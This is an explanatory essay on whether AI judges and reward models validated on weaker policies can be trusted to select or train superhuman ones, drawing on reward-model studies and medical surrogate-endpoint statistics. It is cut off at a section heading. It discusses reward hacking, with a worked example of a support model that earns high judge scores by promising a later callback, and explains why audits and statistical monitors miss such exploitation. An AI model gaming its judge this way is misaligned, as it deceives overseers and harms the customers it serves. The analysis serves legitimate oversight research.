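# Whether AI judges validated on current models can be trusted to train superhuman ones

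## What downstream validation of AI judges is, and what it has shown on current models

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of another model. Developers use judges to decide which of two versions of a system gives better answers. They also use them in training, where the judge's score is the reward that the other model, usually called the policy, learns to increase. Some judges are general-purpose language models prompted to grade answers. Others are reward models, which learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to output a single number for quality.

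A company might run a customer-support model that holds thousands of conversations a day, far more than its staff can read, and have an AI judge score each one from 0 to 10. The company wants to solve customers' problems, and it measures this by whether a customer returns with the same complaint within a week. That outcome is the criterion, which the judge's score ought to predict. In other settings, the criterion might be an expert's verdict, a user's vote or an event in the world.

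People usually check an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with those from another source, item by item. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) reviewed how people use language models as judges and found that they commonly tune the judge, score all the cases, then report how well the scores correlate with a reference metric. They object that this correlation captures only one aspect of validity, agreement with the chosen metric. The comparison also requires labels, which companies use judges to avoid collecting.

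Downstream validation does without them. It tests a judge by whether its scores predict the criterion for the policies that the judge selects or trains. For the support model it would run like this:

1. The company takes several versions of its model, say six, that differ in their training or their instructions.
2. It assigns customers to versions at random, so that no version gets the easy complaints.
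3. The judge scores a sample of each version's conversations, and the company averages the scores by version.
4. A week later the company counts the returning customers for each version.
5. It compares the two lists. If versions with higher scores had lower return rates, and big gaps in one list go with big gaps in the other, the judge has passed.
6. For version seven the company relies on the judge's score and skips the week's wait.

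In one variant, the company trains a separate copy of the same starting model against each of several judges, then sees which copy has the lowest return rate.

No one marks individual conversations right or wrong. The judge can misjudge many of them, as long as its mistakes average out over a version's conversations. But each version of the policy provides only one data point, however many conversations it has. Distinguishing a return rate of 15% from one of 14%, at the conventional 5% significance and 80% power, also takes roughly 19,000 customers per version.

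The validated range of a judge is the set of policies, tasks and amounts of optimisation over which somebody has done this check. Six versions that all handle billing complaints and differ by a paragraph of instructions make a narrow range. If version seven falls outside it, step six is an extrapolation. That step would be safe if changes in the proxy predicted changes in the real outcome across comparable interventions, a property medical statisticians call trial-level surrogacy. The criterion can also mislead, because a customer who gives up and moves to a competitor never returns and so counts as a success.

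### Better than people, and beyond their judgement

People can still assess some policies that outperform them. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades, and anyone who knows the rules can still see who won. The same is true of a support model that settles more complaints than the best human agent, if a supervisor can read the conversation and tell whether the fix was right.

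Suppose instead that the model tells a customer to change eleven network settings because of an interaction between them that no engineer at the company can trace. The supervisor cannot tell good advice from plausible nonsense, and a judge trained on her grades probably cannot either. In the sense that matters for judges, a policy is superhuman when qualified people cannot reliably assess its outputs without help.

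Even when a policy is superhuman, we can still observe whether a customer returns within a week, so downstream validation can still work for outcomes like this. It doesn't work when the criterion is a human verdict, because human verdicts become unreliable at the same point as human supervision.

### How soon, and by whom, the criterion can be known

Tasks differ in this respect more than in any other that bears on validation, and one support conversation can contain every case.

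A program can immediately check some things, such as whether a refund matches the ledger or whether a snippet of code runs. Validating a judge is easy on these tasks, but the judge is also least necessary there, because developers can train on the check itself and need a judge only for what the check doesn't cover.

Other outcomes take longer to observe. It takes a week to see whether a customer returns, it may take years to see the effect of medical advice, and a forecast about 2030 can't be checked until then. Developers can still validate a judge against these outcomes, but only for a past version of the model. A week's delay does little harm if a company updates its model every quarter, but a company that updates daily will be seven versions ahead before the first result arrives.

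Only an expert can settle some questions, such as whether the model explained a warranty clause correctly. For these, the criterion is the expert's opinion, which is reliable as long as the expert can spot the model's errors.

Downstream validation is impossible when nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. Random assignment can show which advice works better for customers on average, but not whether a particular customer would have done better with the advice the model did not give. For a one-off decision such as a merger, there is no average to measure.

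### What researchers have measured

The most direct way to test candidate judges is to train a fresh policy against each one, but this is expensive. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues) puts the cost of training against a judge at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Researchers have therefore looked for a cheaper test that would predict the result, and the usual candidate is accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as how often a judge agrees with the ground truth on which of two outputs is better.

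Three groups have run downstream validation on a scale that allows a comparison. Their papers are *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024; published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025), *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick and colleagues, 2024) and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a language model against a learned reward.

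All three used one or more of these optimisation methods. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers, keeps the one that the judge scores highest and leaves the model unchanged. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the model by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them and shifting the model towards the high scorers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model once on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. The validated ranges are below, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

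| Study | Judges | Starting policy | Optimisation | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, all 8B | Llama-3-instruct-8B | Best of 1,280; PPO with no penalty for drifting from the start | Another of the ten judges |
| Frick and colleagues | 9, from 7B to 340B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO on 8,000 prompts | 12,190 votes by users |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-N, 17 (all 8B) for PPO | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best of 16; PPO with a drift penalty | Scores on standard benchmarks |

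Optimisation pressure is how far selection or training has moved a policy towards whatever the judge scores highly. It is easy to measure for best-of-N, where the KL divergence of the answer distribution from the starting policy is ln N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 0.6 for the best of 4 answers, 1.8 for 16 and 6.2 for 1,280.

**Equally accurate judges can produce policies of different quality.** Researchers can't query human preference at will, so Wen and colleagues used reward models in its place. They trained ten on preference data, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model took a turn as the gold standard, whose judgments were treated as the truth, while the other nine served as imperfect judges, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they optimised one policy against the imperfect judge and another directly against the gold standard, then scored both with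 the gold standard. They divided the first policy's improvement by the second's to measure how much of the available gain survived.

Accuracy predicted this fraction to a degree, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-1,280 and 0.61 under PPO, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. The paper calls the relation weak. Those correlations would be respectable in most fields, and the better reason for caution is that judges of similar accuracy produced policies that kept quite different shares of the gain. Choosing the most accurate judge under PPO gave an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, about what one would get if the choice always came second. The figures are also noisy. In a side experiment that varied the drift penalty, the same judges gave a correlation of 0.48 with no penalty and 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.61 in the main run.

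Equally accurate judges can produce different results. To explain why, Wen and colleagues began with the simplest model of a faulty judge, in which its score r is the true quality r* plus independent noise z. If r* and z are normally distributed with variances σ_r² and σ², each extra point of score brings on average σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²) points of real quality. Half of every gain in score is then real for a judge with 75% accuracy, and about nine-tenths for one with 90%. If these assumptions held, accuracy alone would determine the loss.

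The experiments departed from this. With one gold-standard judge, true scores held up as selection tightened. With another, they fell for nearly every imperfect judge, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. Presumably the judges' errors were distributed differently in the two cases. Random errors dilute a gain, while errors concentrated on one kind of answer can lead selection to favour that kind. These ten judges differ through random label-flipping, which probably does less harm than the errors of real judges. Two side experiments varied what set the judges apart, and accuracy predicted results much less well among judges trained on different amounts of data than among judges built from different models on the same data.

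Frick and colleagues tested reward models against users' votes instead of a synthetic ground truth. They had nine popular reward models score the same 16 sampled answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's preferences. For six days in September 2024, they ran the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote. Only the reward model differed between copies, so differences in the votes reflect the reward model plus noise.

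The nine copies had Arena scores from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. The best copy came close to the 1228 of a model nearly nine times its size from the same family. Four copies scored slightly below the untrained model, and the lowest had learned from the largest judge, which has 340 billion parameters. The confidence interval on each score is about ten points either way, so those four results are best read as no improvement rather than harm from training.

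Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), is a set of tests that need little compute, and the group looked for the ones that would have predicted these results. PPE scores reached a 77% Pearson correlation with the results. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor. How well a judge ranked twenty models, the skill that leaderboards need, had almost no bearing on how well it trained one. Among these top judges, scores on RewardBench, the earlier standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the results.

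The 77% is imprecise. With nine policies, the standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the group picked out its best predictors after seeing the nine results, which tends to make them look better than they are. The group also warns that it tested one base model and one offline training method, DPO. In DPO, the policy never generates new answers and tests them on the judge, so it had little opportunity to find the judge's weak spots. Weak spots may matter anyway, because a judge's score in its worst categories of prompt predicted the outcome better than its average did, with the correlation peaking at 0.80. The group's explanation is that a policy can exploit any domain where its judge is weak.

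Malik and colleagues built a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts in which the judge must pick the one right answer out of four. They then had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers by a small open model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose, the strongest correlation in this literature.

Under PPO, the relation mostly disappeared. Twelve of the seventeen judges were fine-tuned from the same model family as the policy and had learned from the same kind of prompts. Nine of the twelve had benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, yet the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, up from 54.1 before training. The other three, which the group had deliberately made bad, did worse, so benchmark scores separated bad judges from adequate ones but did not show which of the adequate ones were better. Three further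 judges, fine-tuned from Llama 8B Instruct, a different branch of the same family, had the highest benchmark scores of the seventeen. The top one also chose the best answers under best-of-16, but training against it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5.

So one judge ranked first of seventeen at selection but was close to useless for training, even though both tests used the same starting policy and nearly the same criterion. Malik and colleagues found the same split between selection and training on other benchmarks, including PPE. Showing that a judge reliably picks the best of several draft replies therefore validates it only for that task, and the support company cannot assume that it will also work as a training reward.

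Razin and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect this problem. During training the judge sees only the current policy's outputs, so accuracy measured on other models' answers may mislead. But when Wen and colleagues rebuilt their accuracy test from answers sampled from the model under training, the test did not consistently predict training results any better. The two results may be compatible, because all ten of Wen's judges started from the same 8B model as the policy, so the experiment did not vary lineage.

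Two details of Malik's method matter for stronger policies. First, the group tried generating the 16 answers with better models but dropped those models because too many answers were already correct for the choice of judge to make a difference. An immediately checkable criterion can therefore stop distinguishing between judges as the policy improves, long before anyone reaches the limits of human assessment. Second, the group reported the best intermediate checkpoint from each PPO run. This is ordinary practice, but it uses the criterion to decide when to stop, which a developer who has only the judge cannot do.

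### Picking one answer, and telling close rivals apart

A judge that looks good when validated on whole policies can still be poor at choosing between individual answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with stored reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept. But choosing the answer with the highest judge score recovered only 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would have brought over random choice. That answer was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

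The overall correlation partly reflects agreement between the judge and the reference labels about which questions every model answers poorly. Among answers to the same question, which are the ones the judge must choose between, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so two-thirds of its comparisons were ties. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21% to 61% on a matched set of pairs, but the advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget. In a smaller comparison, four other judges recovered between 19% and 48%, and a fifth, GPT-5.2, recovered 69%, so the weakness varies widely between judges. The mix of answers in the test matters as much as the choice of judge. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers raised the same judge's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82.

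Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect between whole systems in *The Progress Illusion*. Judges' correlation with human judgements was low whenever the systems performed about equally well, which is the situation a developer faces when comparing this month's version with last month's. Judges that grade against a single reference model ranked systems well only within certain ranges of capability, even when the overall correlation was high.

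Landesberg's study covers only a single selection by a fixed judge among answers from 70B and 405B models. He explicitly excludes repeated optimisation under policy shift, where the policy changes in response to the judge and the judge then scores the changed policy. The three training studies go one step further, to a single training run against each judge. None of them trained a policy, checked it and trained it again against the same judge, as a company with a live product would. Their policies were 8B models, far weaker than the best systems of 2026, and no group waited for a real-world outcome such as the customer's return.

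### Three ways the evidence could fail to extend

Human evaluators may not be capable enough to judge a model's output, which threatens every criterion based on human approval, including Chatbot Arena votes. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when people judge a reward model by the policy it trains, the evaluation signal is the same as the training signal, so failures in the two will be correlated. For example, if support staff cannot see that a piece of network advice is wrong, they will have trained the judge to favor it, and they will also approve of the policy that gives it.

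Even a sound criterion may come too late. The support company will learn next week how this week's model did, but if it has retrained the model by then, the results will describe a policy it no longer runs. Where the lag is years, the validated range may never include the policy in use.

The policy may also learn to exploit the judge. Training can raise the judge's score by exploiting its errors, without improving the quality the score stands for. This is called reward hacking, and experiments that train policies hard against a learned judge have produced it repeatedly. A judge can pass every check on six ordinary versions of the support model and still have a weakness that none of the six exploited. A seventh version, trained directly on the judge's score, might learn that the judge gives high scores to replies that apologise, close the case and promise a call from a specialist in ten days.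 Few of those customers would complain again within the week, so counting complaints over that week could miss the problem.

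## Statistical conditions for carrying a validated judge over to a new policy

Suppose the support company has checked its judge on six versions of its model and wants to release version seven on the judge's score alone. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades. A cancer trial may need more than ten years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers measure an earlier outcome, such as whether the tumour has gone, as a surrogate for survival. Statisticians have worked out what must be true before a gain on the surrogate can stand in for a gain in survival.

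*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this theory to AI judges. Teams that keep changing an AI product would normally run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and measures the outcome. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a better score from a judge is reason enough to skip that test.

### Four claims that a judge is valid

People who call a judge valid may mean any of four things, which Schultzberg separates by what they compare.

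| Claim | What it compares | What the support company would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | Single outputs | The judge and a supervisor agree on which replies are wrong |
| Cross-system | Whole models | The judge ranks several models in the same order as people do |
| Unit-level | Users within one experiment | The judge's score accounts for the whole difference a new version makes to each customer's outcome |
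| Trial-level | Changes to a system | Changes that raise the score more also cut the return rate more |

Most validation covers the first two rows, but the release decision depends on the last. The reward-model studies by Wen, Frick, Malik and their colleagues did not test the last row either, because they varied the judge and kept the starting policy fixed. Their results show what sort of judge trains a better policy, but testing trial-level surrogacy requires using the same judge across different policy changes.

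The unit-level claim comes from the biostatistician Ross Prentice, who set out criteria for surrogates in 1989. His central condition is that once we know a patient's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment she received doesn't help us predict her final outcome any better. A surrogate that meets this condition in every experiment may still fail to predict which treatments work.

Schultzberg proves by example that a judge can satisfy Prentice's condition in every experiment and still not predict whether a change helps or harms customers. In the example, every change raises the judge's average score by 1 or 2 points. Within each experiment, the customer's outcome depends only on the score and on chance, so the condition holds exactly. But a higher score leads to a better outcome for half of the changes and a worse one for the other half, and the real effect is always +1 or −1. Even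 when the judge's score rises by 2 points, the chance of a real loss is therefore one half, the same as without the judge.

In a second example, a judge fails Prentice's condition even though the judged gain equals the real gain for every change. Individual scores are noisy, so a customer's score doesn't show exactly how much the new version helped her.

In real data, a surrogate can have one property without the other. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 breast-cancer patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Patients with no tumour left at surgery went on to have relapses and other bad events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet drugs that cleared more tumours did not reliably prevent more relapses. The trial-level R², the share of the variation in treatments' effects on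 the real outcome that their effects on the surrogate explain, was 0.03. Trial-level surrogacy was much stronger in 8 trials with 21,480 patients who had early HER2-positive breast cancer, where a treatment's effect on survival without recurrence predicted its effect on overall survival with an R² of 0.85.

Buyse and colleagues give three explanations for the discrepancy, and each has a counterpart in the support company. First, low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures whichever drug they get, just as easy complaints score well and stay solved whichever version handles them. Second, a drug may affect survival in ways that don't show in the tumour, as a reply may annoy a customer in ways the judge doesn't score. Third, doctors treat patients more aggressively when they see that a tumour has persisted, which narrows the gap in survival between the drugs. If the company sends low-scoring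 conversations to human staff for repair, it will also weaken the link between score and outcome, even if the judge is excellent.

### Whether a stronger policy belongs with its predecessors

An R² of 0.85 describes past changes. To apply it to the next one, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects of past changes and the new one are independent draws from a single distribution. He describes this assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability, as the strongest in his paper. The team must define in advance the class of changes the distribution covers, such as prompt edits or replacements of the underlying model.

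This definition does not include capability, so a superhuman policy could belong to the same class as its weaker predecessors if a judged gain of a given size still brought the same real gain as before. That might happen if the judge scores something it can still assess however good the policy becomes, such as whether a reply addressed every question the customer asked.

The link between judged and real gains may not hold for every new policy. It depends on how accurate the judge is, and a judge that can assess a password reset may be unable to assess an interaction between eleven network settings. Each generation of a model is also stronger than the last, rather than a random draw, so the newest is always at or beyond the edge of what the company has observed. A policy trained on the judge's score differs from its predecessors for another reason, which is that training has searched for whatever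 raises that score. Even without exploitation, the rate at which judged gains translate into real ones may change. Schultzberg's model assumes that this rate is constant across a class, and he notes that a quality ceiling would break that assumption. Once nearly every complaint gets solved, for example, a higher score cannot bring many more solutions.

In medicine, a surrogate can become less predictive even when its measurement stays the same. In advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease progressed predicted its effect on survival with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the growing number of effective treatments available after progression. They also warn that a surrogate validated on older drugs may not work for a drug with a new mechanism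 of action. Similarly, a judge validated on current policies may not work for a new kind of policy.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found the same difficulty in a related problem. They asked when simulated responses from language models that replace the human participants in an A/B test reveal the effect on real people. Their method uses human data to learn a calibration function, which converts a simulated response into the expected human one, and applies it to new simulations. This works only if the function stays the same between the human data and the new simulations, a condition they call comparability. Their test can refute surrogacy on past treatments, but a surrogate that passes can still fail on a new treatment. They conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify where language models promise the most benefit.

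When the new data look unlike the old, the resulting error is at most 2B(TV₀ + TV₁), provided outcomes never exceed B in size. TV is the total variation distance between the old and new data in each arm of the experiment. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For a yes/no outcome coded as 1 or 0, B is 1, so the bound guarantees an error of at most 2 percentage points only if the two distances add up to no more than 0.01. A change of model generation would almost never meet that condition, although the bound is a worst case and extra assumptions would tighten it.

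The bound also assumes that the calibration function stays fixed, so it accounts only for changes in the distribution of scores. A more worrying possibility is that a policy exploits the judge and produces a similar distribution of scores that no longer mean what they used to. The distance between the old and new distributions would then be close to zero, but the error could still be large.

Combining many kinds of change in one analysis makes the evidence for a judge look better, but it does not help show that the judge will work on a new policy. Schultzberg constructs two classes of change in which the judge predicts nothing, with an R² of 0 in each. Judged and real gains both average −3 in one class and +3 in the other. Combining the classes gives an R² of 0.81, because the judge can tell them apart. A similar simulation, meant to resemble prompt edits and model replacements, had an R²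 of 0.72 in the first class, 0.02 in the second, and 0.27 for the two together. A release rule fitted to the combined data with a target of 5% harmful releases produced 10.6% in the second class. Schultzberg's extreme case is a team that compares models separated by "capability gulfs" and then uses the result to decide on small product changes. Validating a judge on small changes and then trusting it across a capability gulf is the same mistake in the other direction.

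*Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* presents two models for drug classes with too few trials of their own. Both let a class borrow information from the others, which is a compromise between treating all classes as one and analyzing each separately. One of them also limits the borrowing from classes that look distinctly different. A company could use such a model to supplement a few outcomes from its newest policy with many from older ones. Without any outcomes from the new class, though, the model can't detect that the class is different and can only assume that it resembles the old ones about as much as they resemble each other.

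A company could test the assumption on its own history by fitting the relationship to its weaker models and checking whether it predicts the real gains of the strongest. Success would not prove that the relationship will hold for the next model, but failure would be a reason to doubt it. Xu and colleagues found that some judges rank systems well only within certain ranges of capability, which suggests that failures would be common. The larger obstacle is a lack of data, because a company may have made hundreds of prompt edits but will have replaced its underlying model only a handful of times. Schultzberg's simulations use logs of 100 to 400 past changes, and even with 100, one log in five led to a release rule that exceeded its 5% target for harmful releases.

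### The chance that a judged gain hides a real loss

If the new policy does belong to the class, the log of past changes gives a risk for the next one. Schultzberg works this out for the simplest case, in which judged and real gains follow a joint normal distribution. The calculation needs these quantities:

- μ_S and μ_Y, the average judged gain and the average real gain over past changes;
- V_S and V_Y, the variances of the true judged gains and real gains from change to change;
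- C, the covariance between the two, so that R² = C²/(V_S V_Y);
- e, the standard error of the judged gain for the new change, which shrinks as the judge scores more outputs.

With A = V_S + e², a new change with judged gain x has a real gain that is normally distributed with mean m(x) = μ_Y + (C/A)(x − μ_S) and variance v = V_Y − C²/A. The chance that the change does no good or does harm is then

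P(real gain ≤ 0, given x) = Φ(−m(x)/√v),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

His example also uses a support agent, with gains measured in percentage points. Judged gains average 0.5 with a variance of 4. Real gains, measured as the increase in the share of complaints truly resolved, average 0.05 with a variance of 0.09. The standard error e is 1 and R² is 0.6, so C is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09), or 0.465. For a judged gain of 3 points, A is 5, the expected real gain is 0.05 + (0.465/5) × 2.5 = 0.28 points, and v is 0.09 − 0.465²/5 = 0.047. The chance of a loss is Φ(−0.28/√0.047), or about 10%.

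Repeating the calculation with a weaker relationship shows what happens if version seven does not follow the pattern of the first six. In the last column, the thresholds for an R² of 0.6 and 0.3 are Schultzberg's. The other figures are new calculations using his model.

| R² for the new policy | Expected real gain from a judged gain of 3 points | Chance of a real loss | Judged gain needed to bring the risk down to 10% |
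|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.28 points | 10% | 2.9 points |
| 0.3 | 0.21 points | 21% | 4.8 points |
| 0 | 0.05 points | 43% | No gain is large enough |

With no relationship left, the risk is 43% for any score, because that is the share of all changes in the example that do harm. A company that validated its judge at 0.6 will believe it is taking a 10% risk in all three rows, since the judge's score is 3 points in each. The risk can be even higher than in the bottom row if the relationship has reversed, as it might for a policy that wins points by exploiting the judge. An R² of 0.3 with a negative slope gives a 67% chance that a judged gain of 3 points is a real loss.

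Scoring more conversations reduces e but helps only a little. With an R² of 0.3, even a judged gain measured without error leaves a 15% chance of a loss, because real gains follow judged ones only loosely.

A company must also estimate R² from its log, and the estimate can be too low or too high. Noise in both measurements lowers it, so in the example a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known measurement noise from the observed variances before computing R². The estimate can be too high if the company scores the same conversations whose customers it later counts, because a run of easy customers raises both numbers. When the errors in the two measurements had a correlation of 0.3, the estimated R² was 0.86 instead of 0.6. The estimate can also be too high if the team only ran A/B tests on changes that had passed an informal check. In one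 such case, a true R² of 0.6 was estimated as 1.

The most dangerous distortion is one that the estimated R² does not reveal. Schultzberg simulated a class in which one change in five came from a hidden second group with a weaker and shifted link between judged and real gains. The estimated R² was close to correct (0.34 against a true 0.33), but 26% of the released changes were harmful under a rule meant to limit that share to 10%. A log in which a minority of changes exploited the judge would plausibly show the same pattern.

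To try the method on real outcomes, Schultzberg used the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of experiments in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. After excluding faulty and small experiments, he had 183 pairs of headlines. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described the article's contents, and he compared the difference in ratings with the difference in click rates. The corrected R² was 0.023. The release threshold was 134 points on a 100-point scale, so no headline qualified for release and all were sent to an A/B test.

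This is a weak test of judges, because the judge rated clarity while the outcome was clicks, and a vague headline may well attract more clicks. The ten classes of headline had between 9 and 27 pairs each, too few to establish a relationship within any class. The test shows that the method releases nothing when it finds no relationship, but not that it works when a relationship exists, and the paper contains no real example of a judge that passed.

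Persson and colleagues used the same archive and got a more encouraging result. Their language model's raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on human readers, but calibrating them against human data recovered the rest. They were estimating an average effect and had human outcomes to correct the model. Schultzberg needed the judge to predict which changes would do better than others, as a company would if it wanted to skip collecting human outcomes.

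### Judge errors that differ between the old policy and the new

A judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs it fails. If both are the same for the old and new policies, the judged gain equals the true gain multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95, that factor is 0.85, so the judged gain is 15% smaller than the true gain but has the same sign.

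The trouble starts when the judge is more accurate on one policy than on the other. Let p be the share of the new policy's outputs that are good, and let η_e and η_p be the changes in sensitivity and specificity from the old policy to the new. Schultzberg shows that

judged gain = 0.85 × true gain + η_e p − η_p (1 − p),

where 0.85 is the factor for the judge on the old policy. In his example, the new version is truly 2 points better, with 65% of its replies good, but its style makes the judge 3 points less sensitive to good replies. The judged gain is then 1.7 − 1.95 = −0.25 points. The company would reject a real improvement, and scoring more replies would only make it more confident in the mistake.

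The opposite error, mistaking a loss for a gain, matters more for a policy that has learned to exploit its judge. Suppose sensitivity stays at 0.90, but specificity falls from 0.95 on the old policy to 0.90 on the new one because some of the new policy's bad replies have features that the judge rewards. The old policy gets 66% of replies right and the new one 65%, a true loss of 1 point. The judge passes 0.90 × 66 + 0.05 × 34 = 61.1% of the old replies and 0.90 × 65 + 0.10 × 35 = 62.0% of the new ones, so the loss looks like a gain of 0.9 points. In this example, any true loss smaller than about 2 points would look like a gain.

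As policies improve, the sensitivity term in the formula grows with the share of good outputs and the specificity term shrinks. If 95% of the new policy's replies are good, a 5-point fall in specificity adds only 0.25 points to the judged gain, while a 3-point fall in sensitivity subtracts 2.85. So for a policy that is nearly always right, the larger error in the average is likely to come from correct answers that the judge does not recognise, and training on those scores would push the model away from such answers. The small specificity error is not reassuring if the few remaining bad answers are very harmful, because they barely affect the average.

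People can correct these errors by labelling a sample of outputs from both policies to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each. To detect a fall in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 with the usual 5% significance and 80% power, the company needs about 430 bad outputs from each policy, or over 1,200 labelled outputs per policy if about a third are bad. If the company knows only that neither rate has moved by more than 3 percentage points, a judged gain of −0.25 points is consistent with any true gain from −3.8 to +3.2 points. Neither the labels nor this bound is available for a superhuman policy, because both depend on people who can tell good outputs from bad.

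Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, offer a cheaper check that works on one policy at a time. They first collect some trusted labels for a base policy's outputs and learn a function that converts the judge's score into the expected label. Then they collect perhaps 50 to 200 trusted labels for the new policy and average the differences between the actual and predicted labels. If the average is zero, the conversion still gives the right overall quality for the new policy. If it isn't, they recalibrate or decline to report a quality level.

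One test of whether a validated judge carries over to new policies used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 supplying the trusted labels. The conversion from judge scores to predicted labels was learned on a base policy, Llama 3.3 70B, and then checked on four others. It passed on the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a modified prompt, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed on a policy instructed to give confusing, low-quality answers, where the actual labels averaged 0.31 below the predicted ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

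The most useful result here is that calibration carried over from a 70B model to a 405B one, a real if modest step up in capability. But none of the five policies came close to exceeding GPT-5, which graded them, and because GPT-5 is itself a model, the labels measure only its preferences. The policy that the check flagged was also deliberately made much worse. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge slightly could pass, because if the differences between actual and predicted labels scatter by 0.2, 100 labels will reliably detect an average bias of about 0.06, and detecting a bias of 0.02 takes nearly 800.

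Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that the check can also miss errors that cancel out, since a judge may overrate one kind of answer and underrate another. In a separate test on programming problems, the check did find a smaller bias. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, the average difference was −0.065, so its code was worse than its scores implied.

This check does not need the exchangeability assumption, because it measures each new policy directly. But it requires trusted labels for every new policy, so it cannot certify a judge for a policy whose outputs nobody can label.

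### Drift that nobody can see, and random audits

Before a company relies on its judge, it measures real outcomes for every change. Afterwards, it releases high-scoring changes and drops low-scoring ones without a test, and runs A/B tests only on those in between. In Schultzberg's example, a company willing to accept a 10% risk of error would release changes with a judged gain above 2.94 points, drop those below −3.02 and test the rest. It would then have no measured outcomes for the changes it released or dropped.

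He proves that the remaining data cannot show whether the released changes are doing harm. For any rate of harmful releases, from 0% to 100%, some relationship between judged and real gains fits the tested changes perfectly and produces that rate among the released ones. The company can keep estimating R² from its A/B tests and see no change. Exploitation is especially likely to go unnoticed because its effect would be strongest among the changes with the highest scores.

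In one simulation, a company considers 150 changes in each period and releases about 19 of them based on the judge's score. From the seventh period on, the real gain shrinks as the judged gain rises beyond 2 points, as might happen if teams had begun to exploit the judge. The share of harmful releases then rises to 31%, or about six per period, instead of the promised 10%. A statistical monitor of the A/B tests detects the change in only 1.7% of runs and raises a false alarm before the change in 4.7%.

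The remedy is to audit the judge by running A/B tests on a random share of the changes it would release. Random selection makes the audited changes representative of all those that the company releases. The company need not delay anything, since it can release each change to most users while a small group stays on the old version. With 40% of releases audited, the same simulated company detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three and a half periods after it began. Harmful releases over the rest of the simulation fell from 59 to 23.

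The 40% audit rate is high because there were so few releases. With about 19 per period, the company audits seven or eight, so it needs about 27 audited releases to notice. A company that replaces its underlying model twice a year would need more than a decade to reach 27, even if it audited every replacement. It would do better to make each audit large enough to show whether that replacement was harmful, which means running the A/B test it hoped to avoid.

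Medical regulators have a similar arrangement. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the disappearance of breast tumours as grounds for accelerated approval of a drug given before surgery, although the trial-level evidence for using it as a surrogate for long-term benefit is weak. This gets the drug to patients sooner, but Buyse and colleagues note that the agency still requires evidence of long-term benefit before granting full approval.

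Schultzberg does not discuss superhuman policies, but his argument implies that audits of them help only where someone can still measure the criterion, because an audit replaces the judge's verdict with the criterion. A company can still audit network advice that no engineer understands by counting the customers who come back. But to catch the promise of a call in ten days, it would have to count for longer than a week, and it would release more versions while it waited.

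An audit can do harm when the criterion is an expert's opinion. Engineers who miss the same errors as the judge will agree with its verdicts, and the company will take their agreement as evidence that its judge still works. Auditing more cases would make the company more confident without revealing those errors.

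## Experiments that train a policy against its judge

Researchers have directly measured how fast a judge becomes unreliable once a policy trains on its score, which none of these conditions shows. They optimise a policy against a judge well past the point where a careful developer would stop, and track the policy's quality with a second, better measure.

### How quality rises and then falls

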